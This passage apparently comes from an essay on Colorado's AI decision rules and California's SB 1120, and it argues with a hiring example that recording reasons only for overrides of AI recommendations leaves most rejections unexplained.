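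The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, so an employer could accept it and send the notices instead of proving independence. The employer would still have to describe the tool's role to each person it turned down and keep records showing compliance for three years. If the record gave no reasons for a decision, the employer could say little more than that a manager saw a low score and agreed with it.

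The standard is higher when someone asks for a human review. The Colorado General Assembly requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Staney adds that AI is not allowed to assist. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must support this with specific evidence. If the reviewer upholds the original rejection, a system that requires reasons only for overrides would record none, although this is when the applicant most wants to know that a person considered the case.

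Employers may feel little pressure to comply at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and through 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation. The rules become final 20 days after publication. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that a court order also bars enforcement until 14 days after a judge rules on a motion by the AI company xAI, which is challenging the law.

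### Explaining departures and explaining outcomes

There is a good legal argument for asking people to explain why they override an AI recommendation. If a lender's tool recommends loans for two applicants with the same income and debts, and an officer refuses one of them, that applicant deserves to know why. The reason might be a forged payslip or prejudice, and an appeal body can check a written reason more easily than the officer's memory of it. Records of overrides can also reveal patterns, such as Kentucky judges overriding the bail recommendation more often for Black defendants.

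But people usually appeal because a decision went against them, whatever the software recommended. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, and the employer asks managers for a reason only when they override the software.

| | Tool recommended an interview | Tool recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| **Interviewed** | 35, no reason | 5, with a reason |
| **Rejected** | 5, with a reason | 155, no reason |

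The employer has reasons for all ten departures from the AI's recommendations, so it can check consistency. But it has reasons for only 5 of the 160 people it rejected. For the other 155, a Colorado employer would have to show that the manager did more than look at a score.

Requiring a reason for every rejection would fill that gap, but it would also favour interviews. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, similarly favours approving care in health insurance. An insurer's AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers in the state must also give clinical reasons for such a denial.

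These duties apply to a denial whether the professional is following the tool or overriding it, so the insurer needs a record in either case. When the tool's output points towards denial, the duties also make overriding it easier than agreeing, because the professional has to review the patient's case and give clinical reasons to deny care but not to approve it.
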